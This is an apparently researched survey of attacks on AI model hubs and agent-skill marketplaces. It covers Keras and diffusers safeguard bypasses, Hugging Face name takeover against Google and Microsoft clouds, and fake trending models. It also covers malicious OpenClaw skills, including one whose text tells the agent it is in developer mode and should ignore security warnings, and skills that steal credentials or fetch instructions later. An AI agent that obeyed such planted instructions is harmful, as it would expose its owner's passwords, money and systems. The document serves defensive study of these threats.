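### Formats and settings that users believe are safe

Some libraries offer a "safe" way to load a complete model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, September 2025) examined two of these and found six previously unknown flaws, all of which let a model file run an attacker's code.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, stores a model's structure as a text description. Its "safe mode", which is on by default, rejects layers with embedded Python code. But the description could name an existing Python function as a layer, including one that runs system commands, and Keras would call it. Keras's developers then restricted which functions a file could name, but the researchers got around this with a function inside Keras that turned safe mode off. They also found that safe mode had no effect on an older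 file format, and that Keras gave no warning of this.

Hugging Face created the other library, Skops, as a secure alternative to pickle. It lists a model's unfamiliar components for users to approve individually. Two of the three flaws let Skops check one component and then use another. The maintainers of both libraries have fixed the flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary.

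With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their test attacks to the hub several weeks after the flaws became public. Two malicious Skops files received the overall label "Safe", although none of the hub's scanners supported the format. A label such as "not scanned" would be more accurate and would not disadvantage publishers.

The team also asked 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models how comfortable they would be running certain lines of code. The average rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with Keras's safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media. Some extra confidence was justified, because safe mode does block the simplest attack, but most respondents seem to have taken the setting's name as a guarantee.

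Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file format can't guarantee security. Their conclusion is convincing for formats that describe a whole model, because the loader has to turn the description back into working code. It applies less to safetensors, which holds only weights. The team left both safetensors and GGUF for future research.

### The diffusers flaws

Refusing custom code protects users only if the software enforces the refusal. In July 2026, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. People download the library about seven million times a month, according to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026). The flaws let a malicious repository run its code even if the user had left trust_remote_code at its default, off, as GitLab's *Advisories for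 Pypi/Diffusers package* confirms.

The library checked for custom code while it was downloading a model, then loaded the model in a separate step without checking again. An attacker could exploit any difference between the two steps:

- A Python file with a particular name escaped the check, but the loading step treated it as custom code and ran it. The model then worked normally, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.
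- The library fetched the settings first and the other files in a second request. An attacker who changed the repository in between, a gap of about 0.3 seconds, could add code after the check. This would rarely catch any one user, but the owner of a popular repository could make the change again and again until it caught somebody.
- If a user combined a model from one repository with code from another, the library looked for the code in the wrong repository. If the model was already on the user's disk, it skipped the check altogether.

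Zaban and Shani report no real attack that used these flaws. They told Hugging Face about the first two in March, and at the end of April it released a version that makes the check where the code is loaded. This closes the gap without restricting what anyone may publish.

They also found a related weakness in transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. After a user approves a repository's code, the repository's owner can replace it in the moment before the library fetches it. Transformers prints a warning that the file is new but runs it anyway. Pinning the version prevents this.

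The diffusers fix protects only people who install it, and people can take years to update. Digregorio and colleagues found that after an important Keras security update, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

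## Reused names and impersonated publishers

Scanners and safer formats address what is inside a file, not who published it. In 2025, researchers showed they could take over names that genuine publishers had given up. In 2026, an attacker copied the page of an OpenAI model and faked enough popularity to put the copy at the top of Hugging Face's trending list.

### How a name changes hands

Only one Hugging Face account can hold a given name at a time, so nobody can register a second Qwen. But when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. Two members of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two ways to exploit this in *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025).

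They use an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Other people's software loads it under the name DentalAI/toothfAIry.

Suppose DentalAI deletes its account. Its model, toothfAIry, disappears too, and programs that request it get a 404 ("not found") error. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI, creates a repository called toothfAIry and fills it with malicious files. The errors stop, and every program that still uses the old name downloads the attacker's version. The errors give users some warning, but someone who sees them stop on their own may well assume that the hub had a temporary fault.

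The other route starts with a transfer. A company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI and moves toothfAIry to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working unchanged. The redirect still works after Dentalligence deletes the old account. But if an attacker registers the name DentalAI and creates a new toothfAIry repository, the hub delivers that repository instead of following the redirect. Programs then load the attacker's model without any error. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that this lack of downtime makes the switch less suspicious.

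Redirects used to be less reliable. In one 2022 case, the transformers library failed to load a model under its old name, although web browsers followed the redirect, according to *How to change your username*, a 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum. Developers fixed a related fault that August. Such a failure is inconvenient, but it makes a programmer look up the new name.

Hugging Face also meant new repositories to take priority over redirects. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url*, a user called patrickramos described renaming a repository, deleting it and creating a new one under the original name, but the old link still led to the deleted one. Someone replying on behalf of the hub blamed the browser's stored data and said that a recent change should fix the problem for good. Giving the new repository priority is right when the same person owns both, but dangerous when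 a stranger has registered the old name.

### How the researchers got into Google's and Microsoft's clouds

Many companies pick a model from a cloud provider's catalogue, and the provider fetches it from Hugging Face and runs it. Saraf and Balassiano searched two such catalogues for models whose publishers had deleted their accounts.

Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green check mark means Google has verified that a model can be deployed there. The researchers found several models that had the mark but no longer had a publisher. They registered one of the abandoned publisher names, created a model with the original model's name and put a reverse shell in it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, it connected to their server and gave them access to the container it was running in, a closed-off part of a machine with limited access to the rest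 of Google's cloud.

The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Sambasivam (2025) of Microsoft had announced in May 2025 that Azure developers could use more than ten thousand Hugging Face models. The researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the running service that answers requests to the model, and called this an initial access point into the user's Azure environment. An attacker's further access would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to do.

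The researchers removed both backdoors after the tests. They showed that the attack was possible but reported no case of a criminal using it.

They also searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to models under names anyone could register. They gave no exact count and did not estimate how many people used the affected code. Some of the names were in default settings, which are easy to miss because the user never types them. Others were in documentation and example notebooks. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered several vulnerable models.

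### What the companies changed

Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now checks every day for orphaned models, meaning those whose publisher's account no longer exists. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can't deploy them. The check requires nothing of honest publishers, but it may miss an attacker who registers a deleted account's name before the next daily check, because the account would then exist again. Google would catch this only if it also checked whether the account had changed hands, and the researchers describe only a search for missing publishers.

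Neither Unit 42's report nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentioned any change by Microsoft at the time. By July 2026, however, Microsoft had a new system that avoids most of the problem. According to Microsoft's description, published by Hugging Face (2026), the company downloads a model's weights once, checks them against the model's page and stores them in Azure. Customers then receive the stored copy. Someone who later takes over the publisher's name can't change that copy, although they could still do harm if they held the name when Microsoft made it. The description doesn't mention Unit 42's research, so it is unclear whether the research prompted the new design.

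What Hugging Face changed is less clear. The researchers informed the company too, but wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Its documentation page *Repository Settings* covers who may rename or transfer a repository, but not whether the old name stays reserved. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists five changes between May 28 and June 30, 2026, none of them about the reuse of names. In the forum thread on usernames, a user who doesn't work for Hugging Face had searched the public documentation and could not establish whether the hub keeps an organisation's old name after a change, or for how long. The company may have tightened its rules without announcing it. Until it says so, the safer assumption is that someone else can take a deleted name.

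Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names, according to a reply on its behalf in the thread *Claiming inactive username*. An attacker therefore can't claim a well-known name just because its owner has stopped logging in.

### Pinning and missed updates

Users can protect themselves against reused names by pinning, which means downloading one exact version of a model. The loading functions in transformers have a revision option, which a programmer can set to a commit identifier, a long string that the version-control system Git calculates from the contents and history of the repository. An attacker who recreates DentalAI/toothfAIry can't in practice produce different files with the same identifier, so the download fails.

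The setting also accepts a branch name or a label such as "v1.0", but these offer no protection here because the new owner of the account can reuse either for malicious files.

Pinning does not bring back a model that its publisher has deleted. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend that organisations scan a model and then keep their own copy of it. Storing large models is expensive, but the organisation no longer depends on the hub to keep the name or the files.

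The main drawback of pinning is missed updates. If a publisher corrects a faulty chat template or fixes a security hole in custom code, a pinned program keeps using the old files until someone changes the identifier. Someone should examine each new version before making that change, because a team that updates automatically loses most of pinning's protection. A company that depends on three models can manage this, but it is too much work for a hobbyist who tries several new ones every week.

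Missed updates matter less for weights than for code, because the weights in a safetensors file can't contain a software flaw that someone later discovers. Microsoft's catalogue takes advantage of this difference by storing copies of the weights while automatically updating the software that runs them.

### The fake privacy filter

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds personal information in text and blacks it out. Its name on Hugging Face was openai/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes malicious code that researchers found on May 7 in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

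HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, which means registering a name that people will mistake for a familiar one. The classic version relies on a spelling mistake, but here the attacker kept the model's name unchanged and chose an account name that starts like OpenAI's and ends with a common abbreviation for open-source software. A program with OpenAI's repository name in its code would not have fetched the fake. The attack targeted people browsing or searching the hub.

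The attacker also copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word. The copy linked to OpenAI's own PDF. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems. The loader printed fake training results to look like a normal program. On Windows, it installed malware that took screenshots and stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data and other sensitive files.

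Leaving trust_remote_code off would not have protected the victims, because they started the program themselves. Most models do not require users to run a separate script, so the instruction to run one should have been a warning sign. But people who often try new AI software are used to following setup instructions from a project's page.

### How the attacker faked popularity

The fake reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list. In less than 18 hours it collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer examined the names of the accounts behind the likes:

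| Pattern of the account name | Accounts |
|---|---|
| First name, hyphen, last name and three digits | 504 |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 |
| Anything else | 10 |

More than 98% of the names fit one of the two patterns. Real people also choose names like these, so a name is weak evidence that any single account is fake. But 667 real people would have chosen much more varied names, and HiddenLayer reasonably concluded that somebody had generated most of the accounts automatically.

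Some of the same accounts followed another user, anthfu. On April 24, about two weeks before HiddenLayer's discovery, that account had uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical loader. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the other five had names that suggested GGUF conversions. Converted models are good cover for an attacker because people are used to downloading them from accounts they don't know.

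HiddenLayer thinks the download figure was almost certainly inflated too. This is harder to investigate because people can download public models without an account, leaving no user names to study. The total averages nearly four downloads a second over 18 hours, which a simple script could produce. Nobody knows how many of the downloads came from people, or how many of those people ran the loader on Windows.

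The fake repository's ratio of likes to downloads also looked plausible. It had one like for every 366 downloads, while the genuine Qwen3.8-27B had one for every 404 in October.

It isn't clear which of the numbers put the fake at the top of the trending list. A user asked on the forum what determines the list's order (*What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models*), and the only reply, from another user, was that the criteria were probably not public.

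Hugging Face already knew that people manipulated the trending list. In March 2024, Rowdy013 complained in *Spam* that an application's owner was liking it from multiple accounts to make it trend. The owner denied knowing about the accounts, and a member of Hugging Face's team promised to defend the application against "inauthentic likes". The hub's content policy, quoted in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, bans "inauthentic behavior". The attacker broke this rule, but the hub did not detect several hundred similar accounts in time to keep the fake out of first place.

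Hugging Face quickly removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it, but the trending list had already promoted the fake. Such a list is especially useful to an attacker because it favours new repositories, which few people have had time to examine.

Attackers can also publish many malicious pages instead of relying on a high rank. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported in December that attackers were promoting fake computer game cheats through 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories. One installer contained a program that steals data from Windows computers.

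### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

In a campaign that began in September 2026, an attacker imitated a model family rather than a publisher, presenting malicious repositories as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The security company Pluto Security found 31 of these repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The targets were probably people who run models on servers with powerful graphics processors, which are also good for mining cryptocurrency.

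The most popular fake, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If the user had allowed custom code, a script installed a mining program, disguised it as a normal Linux process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also removed miners that other attackers had installed, and some versions opened a reverse shell.

The repository had 28,412 downloads by October 28, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warned that this was not the number of infected servers. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which is not much for 28,000 downloads. Either few downloads led to an infection or most infections were short. In one case, nine machines that seemed to belong to the same cluster started mining together and stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

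The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog missed the threat, which was again ordinary Python. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote the report, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy was still available from another account.

An earlier fake was also presented as a Qwen2 model and had no real weights. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that contained a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file with a reverse shell. People or programs downloaded it 108 times in three days in March. When the repository was discovered, every scanner on the hub had either found no issue or not yet finished its check.

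A hub could easily detect repositories like these two, because even a very small language model needs far more than ten kilobytes of weights. It shouldn't block every repository without weights, since some are legitimate, such as a page a publisher prepares before a release. Instead, the repository page and the hub's download function could clearly warn users that the repository contains no working model. An attacker could get around this check by including a real model, as others have done, but it would cause honest publishers almost no inconvenience.

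### Retiring names

Hugging Face could stop the takeover of deleted accounts by never releasing their names. This would protect every user, including those who don't know about pinning. In *Child Thread*, a discussion of Rust's package registry, one participant notes that a survey of possible designs lists a ban on reclaiming names as a requirement.

A complete ban on reusing names would be unfair to some honest users. MaxwellMeyer, for example, had registered the name PramaLLC as a personal account and later wanted it for an organisation. Hugging Face lets users change their name only once, and MaxwellMeyer had already done so, so its staff renamed the personal account and freed the old name. Under a strict ban, the organisation would have needed a different name. Vercel, a web-hosting company, delays the reuse of names, and Rodrigo (2026) complained of being locked out of two names that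 had both belonged to the same person's accounts. Keeping names out of use also leaves fewer for newcomers, and GitHub prohibits people from holding account names for future use.

A waiting period such as Vercel's seems like a sensible compromise, but it would help only after a deletion, not after a transfer. When a publisher deletes a model, programs that use it fail, and the wait gives people time to notice and remove the old name. After a transfer, the redirect keeps those programs working, so nobody has a reason to change the name in their code, and the danger is the same after six months as on the first day.

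For transferred models, Hugging Face could instead let only the original owner replace a redirect. Someone who registered DentalAI later could publish new models there, but requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry would still go to Dentalligence. GitHub is stricter with actions, the reusable steps in automated software builds. According to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*, calls to an action in a renamed repository fail with an error. This is safer than a redirect that a stranger can replace, but it breaks working software whenever an honest publisher changes a name.

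The best rule for a hub is probably to retire the full name of any public repository that people have downloaded, and to let staff make exceptions for owners who can prove who they are. The account name could become available again, because a new owner of the name DentalAI would have little legitimate reason to publish another model called toothfAIry. The new owner could still exploit the old company's reputation by publishing a model under a different name, so a hub might also want to retire the account names of its most popular publishers.

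### Protecting rankings

None of these rules would have stopped the fake privacy filter, because its name was new. Pinning would not have helped either, because the loader fetched its commands from a public website, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing the repository. A publisher badge can help people tell OpenAI's account from an imitation if they look for it.

Better protection for rankings would have reduced the attacker's audience. A hub could ignore likes from new or coordinated accounts and wait for its scans to finish before letting a repository trend. Filters that look only for certain patterns in names would soon fail, because an attacker can generate more varied names. Accounts with a long, believable history are harder to fake, though attackers could buy or steal some.

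Staff could also review each repository before it enters the top ten, which would be practical because few repositories get that far. In this case, a reviewer would have found a new account with a copy of OpenAI's page and an instruction to run a script. The hub could also search for copied pages automatically. Honest people who convert models often reuse the original description, so linking copied pages to the original would be fairer than banning them.

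These measures would reduce openness very little. Anyone could still publish immediately, and anyone with a link could still download the files, but an unknown developer with a popular new model might have to wait a day or two to appear on the trending list. The measures would be less effective against the fake Qwen2 models, which drew far fewer downloads and may not have depended on that list.

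## Agent skills on ClawHub: from open uploading to screening

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a free AI agent that handles email, messages, files and online accounts. People run it on their own computers, often on a machine that stays on all day. Its users get skills from ClawHub, which opened with almost no checks and took in hundreds of malicious uploads within weeks. ClawHub then added several kinds of screening and, unlike Hugging Face, now blocks some uploads automatically.

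### What a skill contains and what it can reach

A skill is a folder built around one text file, SKILL.md, which contains instructions for the agent on when to use the skill and what to do. The folder may also hold scripts, reference material and a list of the permissions the skill needs. According to *ClawHub Security Signals*, a May 2026 paper from OpenClaw and Nvidia by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, the agent uses a short description to decide whether a skill would help with the current task and, if so, loads the full text.

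From then on the skill works with all of the agent's permissions. According to Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools, a skill on OpenClaw can run commands, read and change files, use stored credentials and send messages through the owner's email, Slack or WhatsApp. It can also write to the agent's long-term memory, so a planted instruction may still be there after the user has deleted the skill. OpenClaw can run tools in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, but The Hacker News, citing HiddenLayer, reported in February 2026 that tools had full access to the computer unless the user switched the sandbox on.

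An agent carries out the instructions in a skill's documentation, whereas the documentation in an ordinary software package does nothing by itself. 1Password, which makes a password manager, points out that the shared specification for skills places no restrictions on this text. An attacker can therefore steal the same passwords with a sentence telling the agent to read a settings file and send it to a web address as they could with a script. The language model behind the agent may refuse, but the attacker can use the same text to persuade it. Snyk gives an example that takes no programming knowledge to write, a skill whose text first tells the agent that it is in developer mode and should ignore security warnings, then instructs it to run a setup script.

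### The rules when ClawHub opened

In the first weeks of 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, which did not review uploads. The age rule hardly inconvenienced honest publishers and kept banned attackers from returning the same day with a new account, but it did not stop those who had prepared accounts in advance. Snyk counted under 50 new skills a day in mid-January and over 500 a day in early February.

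The first known attack came between January 27 and 29, when at least 14 malicious skills appeared, posing as tools for cryptocurrency trading and wallets. One of them reached ClawHub's front page before its removal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. OpenSourceMalware, which discovered the skills, found many of the harmful instructions in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, and needed only a few minutes to find the first one.

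### What the audits of early 2026 found

The security company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent called Alex. A researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding. Koi counted 341 malicious skills (11.9%), and 335 of them seemed to belong to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The campaign's skills had professional-looking pages with a "Prerequisites" section, which instructed users to install a helper program first. Windows users had to download a ZIP archive with a password that prevented antivirus programs from scanning its contents. Mac users had to copy a command from a public text-sharing site into the Terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, which steals browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and documents. Criminals rent the program for $500 to $1,000 a month.

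Much of the campaign looks mass-produced. Dozens of skills shared a base name, such as youtube-summarize or wallet-tracker, and differed only in five random characters at the end. The attackers presented 111 skills as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities. They gave another 29 skills names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool.

Some of the six skills outside the campaign were harder to spot than those in it. Two did search Polymarket, a prediction market, but one line among hundreds of lines of working code opened a reverse shell whenever the user ran a search. Another, rankaj, posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address.

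On February 16, Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824, more than double its earlier count. The marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell to about 7.7%.

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in the same weeks as Koi's first audit. Its results come in three sizes:

- 1,467 skills (36.8%) had at least one security flaw of any kind.
- 534 (13.4%) had at least one flaw that Snyk rated critical.
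- 76 (1.9%) were malicious, as human reviewers confirmed. Eight of these were still available when Snyk published its results on February 5.

Snyk's own figures contradict its headline of "1467 Malicious Payloads". *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a later and more careful version of the research, treats the less severe categories as signs of exposure to attack. Snyk first reported hard-coded passwords or keys in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, but the figure in the later version is 34 skills, or less than 1%.

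Snyk also reported that its detectors for critical flaws caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills. The true rate may be lower, because the team had found those skills by checking what its own scanners flagged, so the test would not have included any malicious skill that the scanners missed.

A third audit, *ClawdPwned*, appeared at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It checked 2,556 public skills against a standard list of ten risks in software that uses language models, and judged 49 of them (1.9%) likely to be malicious. One collected LinkedIn passwords and login codes, another planted the attacker's text in the agent's memory, and a third helped people manipulate Reddit votes with multiple accounts. According to the abstract, 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but no whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage, so it must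 have been calculated from a different total.

One of the study's examples, the skill buy-anything, is harder to classify. It collected full credit card details and made purchases by itself. A shopping assistant needs some way to get payment details, so a careless author could have written much the same skill without intending to steal.

### Malicious skills and insecure ones

A second report by Snyk (2026) covers only careless authors. It found that 283 of the 3,984 skills exposed passwords or access keys, for example by having the agent include them in its conversation with the language model, where they could end up in logs. Snyk stressed that these were working, popular skills, not active malware. Their users may still have passwords exposed, but banning the publishers would be the wrong response.

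OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* also distinguishes malicious or misleading skills from flawed ones. Users can report the first kind to ClawHub, but they should report a flaw in a skill's code to its publisher, because ClawHub doesn't repair other people's skills. This spares honest authors from having their work removed over a mistake, but it leaves users exposed if the author no longer maintains the skill.

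Some skills are powerful without being malicious or badly made. Koc and colleagues published ClawHub's automatic verdicts on 67,453 skills as of May 31, with 61.9% rated clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means that a user should read the findings before installing. One suspicious skill was a television remote control from a known OpenClaw maintainer, who had not properly disclosed that it also accepted commands through Telegram. The 206 skills classified as malicious included a browser tool that openly advertised ways around websites' bot detection and posed more of a threat to the websites than to the person who installed it.

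These differences in definition account for much of the spread in the published totals:

| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16 | over 10,700 | Malicious | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Snyk, early February | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Snyk, early February | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
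| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues, May 31 | 67,453 | Automatic verdict of malicious | 206 | 0.3% |

Counting copies also affects the totals. Koi counted every ClawHavoc skill separately, so that campaign makes up 98% of its first total, and Snyk counted a malicious skill again if it reappeared under a new name. The low figure for May dates from after ClawHub had removed the early campaigns or blocked their skills, and it depends on what the automatic system could recognise.

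The gap between Koi's 341 and Snyk's 76 is harder to explain, since both companies examined nearly the same hub within about a week. Snyk's detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub, close to Koi's 11.9%. Perhaps both companies flagged largely the same skills and Snyk's reviewers confirmed only some of them. Other audits are narrower than their totals suggest. Lakera, for example, collected 4,310 skills but analysed only 221 in depth.

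### How ClawHub added checks

ClawHub first responded by adding a report button in early February, after the first findings. ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three users had reported it, and moderators could then restore the skill, delete it or ban the account. Automatic hiding works quickly and needs few staff, but four accounts could also have used it to hide a competitor's skill. ClawHub therefore limited each user to 20 open reports and threatened to ban people who abused the system. Its current rules still warn against abuse but no longer specify how many reports hide a skill.

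Automatic scanning followed on February 7, according to HEAL Security's report on that day's OpenClaw release (2026). OpenClaw described the process in its announcement. ClawHub packs the skill into a ZIP file and calculates a digital fingerprint, which VirusTotal looks up in its database. If VirusTotal has no earlier analysis, it scans the files and has a language model read the whole package, starting with SKILL.md, to determine what the skill would do. ClawHub approves skills the model classifies as harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

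At the time, the scan ran after publication, so there was probably a short period when people could install an unchecked skill. OpenClaw also acknowledged that a harmful instruction written in ordinary language "won't trigger a virus signature".

ClawHub's own reviewer, ClawScan, deals with that problem more directly. It was running by February 11, the date of one skill's verdict in ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026). ClawScan also uses a language model, and it mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested permissions and contents are consistent with each other. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* states that "Powerful behavior is not automatically bad." For example, asking for a blog's password fits the purpose of a skill that publishes posts there, but not that of a calculator.

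On June 1, OpenClaw announced that it was adding SkillSpector, Nvidia's scanner for agent skills. Each skill also received a Skill Card, which shows who published it, what it can do and what ClawScan found. OpenClaw said ClawHub verifies this information itself rather than taking it from the publisher's description. By then the checks took place before a skill entered the catalogue, as Mitchell (2026) also reported in *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks*.

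ClawHub has since added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. Because A.I.G can't yet inspect compiled Python files, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them. This rule is sensible, since an honest publisher can nearly always upload the readable version instead. OpenClaw's earlier list of audit components included VirusTotal, but the current list doesn't. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, it has given up a useful check, since VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills judged malicious in the May data.

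SkillSpector had flagged only 14 of those 206 malicious skills, but Koc and colleagues report that the other 192 had no SkillSpector result, so it apparently flagged every malicious skill it assessed. They still take the low count as evidence that the scanners look for different kinds of danger. Their broader finding, that the scanners usually flag different skills, is more convincing. At least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner, and just 468 had flags from all three.

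#### Holds, bans and account checks

ClawHub has also added rules about publishers, though it is less clear when. A moderation hold hides a publisher's skills, or makes new ones start out hidden, until someone reviews the problem. The current rules add a daily check for abusive publishing. A publisher who crosses a threshold gets an automatic warning, and if nothing has improved by the next scan after the deadline, ClawHub may ban the account automatically. An earlier version of the rules from OpenClaw mentioned bans but not this automatic step.

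OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* lists the behaviour that moderators look for, such as flooding the hub with near-identical skills, inflating download counts and opening new accounts to get around a ban. The ClawHavoc skills would have broken the rule against near-identical skills even if no scanner had recognised the malware. A legitimate publisher with hundreds of skills might also attract attention, so the rules allow large catalogues if the skills differ and people use them.

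ClawHub still has an age requirement for GitHub accounts. Release notes from June 3 show that OpenClaw was still maintaining the check (OpenClaw, 2026), but its documentation now says only that an account must be "old enough". The minimum may have risen to 14 days, since a user's guide on ClawHub quotes an error message with that number. ClawHub does not generally require publishers to prove who they are, although staff examine evidence when someone claims a disputed name.

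### Five skills that got through

Unit 42 looked for malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main defences. It found five that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two of the skills offered help with TradingView, a website for market charts. The attacker reused the ClawHavoc method, changing only the malware and the server behind it. A "prerequisite" sent the agent to a text-sharing site, and the command there downloaded a program that steals data from Macs. ClawHub had given one of the skills a "Pass" and the other no verdict. This is the most embarrassing of the failures, since more than 300 skills had used the same method three months earlier.

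The third, omnicogg, contained the malware from February, but the attacker had added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters to the file. Many scanners skip very large files to save time. VirusTotal found nothing wrong with omnicogg, and the skill was still available in mid-May, although JFrog had publicly described it in March. A 22-megabyte text file has no obvious legitimate use, so ClawHub could close this gap by refusing to approve any skill that it can't scan completely.

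The other two contained no conventional malware. The skill money-radar posed as an adviser on banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time somebody used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The last, letssendit, had many people's agents pay cryptocurrency into one wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and sell it when outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

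OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so readers can't calculate the screening's failure rate from its review. Attackers got past the checks in all five cases, twice with a method the platform already knew about, but this doesn't show that the checks were useless. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such skills, including a product from Koi.

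### Content fetched later and harmful instructions in plain language

A scanner at the hub can examine only the files that the publisher uploads. If a skill tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a website, the dangerous part can stay off the hub. The attacker can keep that website harmless until the skill passes review, or change it months later. Daily rescans and version pinning don't help, because the files on ClawHub stay the same.

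Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that shows no sign of bad intent. Every few hours, an agent with the skill checks for a new version and, if there is one, replaces the skill's instructions with text from Moltbook's server. Whoever controls that server can therefore give new instructions to every agent with the skill.

The team recommends that publishers make skills self-contained and leave updates to the hub. A rule against fetching and running outside content would affect relatively few skills, since Snyk found the practice in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 21% of the malicious ones. Banning all outside content would disrupt many more, because about 17.7% of skills fetch material such as web pages or social media posts, often as their whole purpose. But the narrower rule would have missed money-radar, which fetched a product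 list and no code.

Scanners have a different problem with harmful instructions in ordinary language. A virus has recognisable byte patterns, and a pickle file has to name the function it calls, but a sentence can express the same request in many ways. The request may also be legitimate, since "Send these notes to this address" is appropriate in a backup skill but not in a weather skill. In the May data, SkillSpector's warning about sending data out appeared in 1,196 skills that ClawScan judged clean and in 996 that it judged suspicious, so the warning alone is almost no help in judging intent.

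ClawScan uses a language model because it can compare an instruction with the skill's stated purpose. Attackers can adapt to this too, by inventing a purpose that justifies the access they want and describing it openly. They can also test their wording in advance, because publishers have been able to submit unpublished skills for a scan since June, and OpenClaw has released ClawScan with the same settings that ClawHub uses. That openness also lets outside researchers find mistakes and honest authors fix problems before publishing. ClawHub can see who submits a skill for a scan, but not what attackers try on their own computers.

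Stricter verdicts would catch more attacks, but 37.8% of skills already count as suspicious, and users will probably ignore warnings that common.

### Limiting what a skill can do

A different approach is to restrict every skill's permissions, so that a mistaken verdict does less harm. The fake weather tool rankaj needed access to a weather service, but not to the agent's credentials or any other site. Software that enforced those limits would have prevented the theft even if nobody had recognised the skill as malicious.

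*ClawdPwned* proposes three measures of this kind:

- A permission manifest lists the files, websites and tools that a skill may use, and the agent's software refuses everything else.
- With secret scoping, each skill receives only the credentials for its own task. A YouTube skill could not read the owner's email password.
- Confirmation for individual actions makes the agent ask its owner before a risky step such as a payment.

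ClawHub already asks publishers to declare the permissions and credentials their skills need, and its audits compare these declarations with the skills' contents. A declaration by itself protects only users who read it. Limits on what skills can access have to apply on the user's computer and cover the whole agent. 1Password warns against relying on controls for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, because a skill can bypass MCP by using terminal commands or its own scripts.

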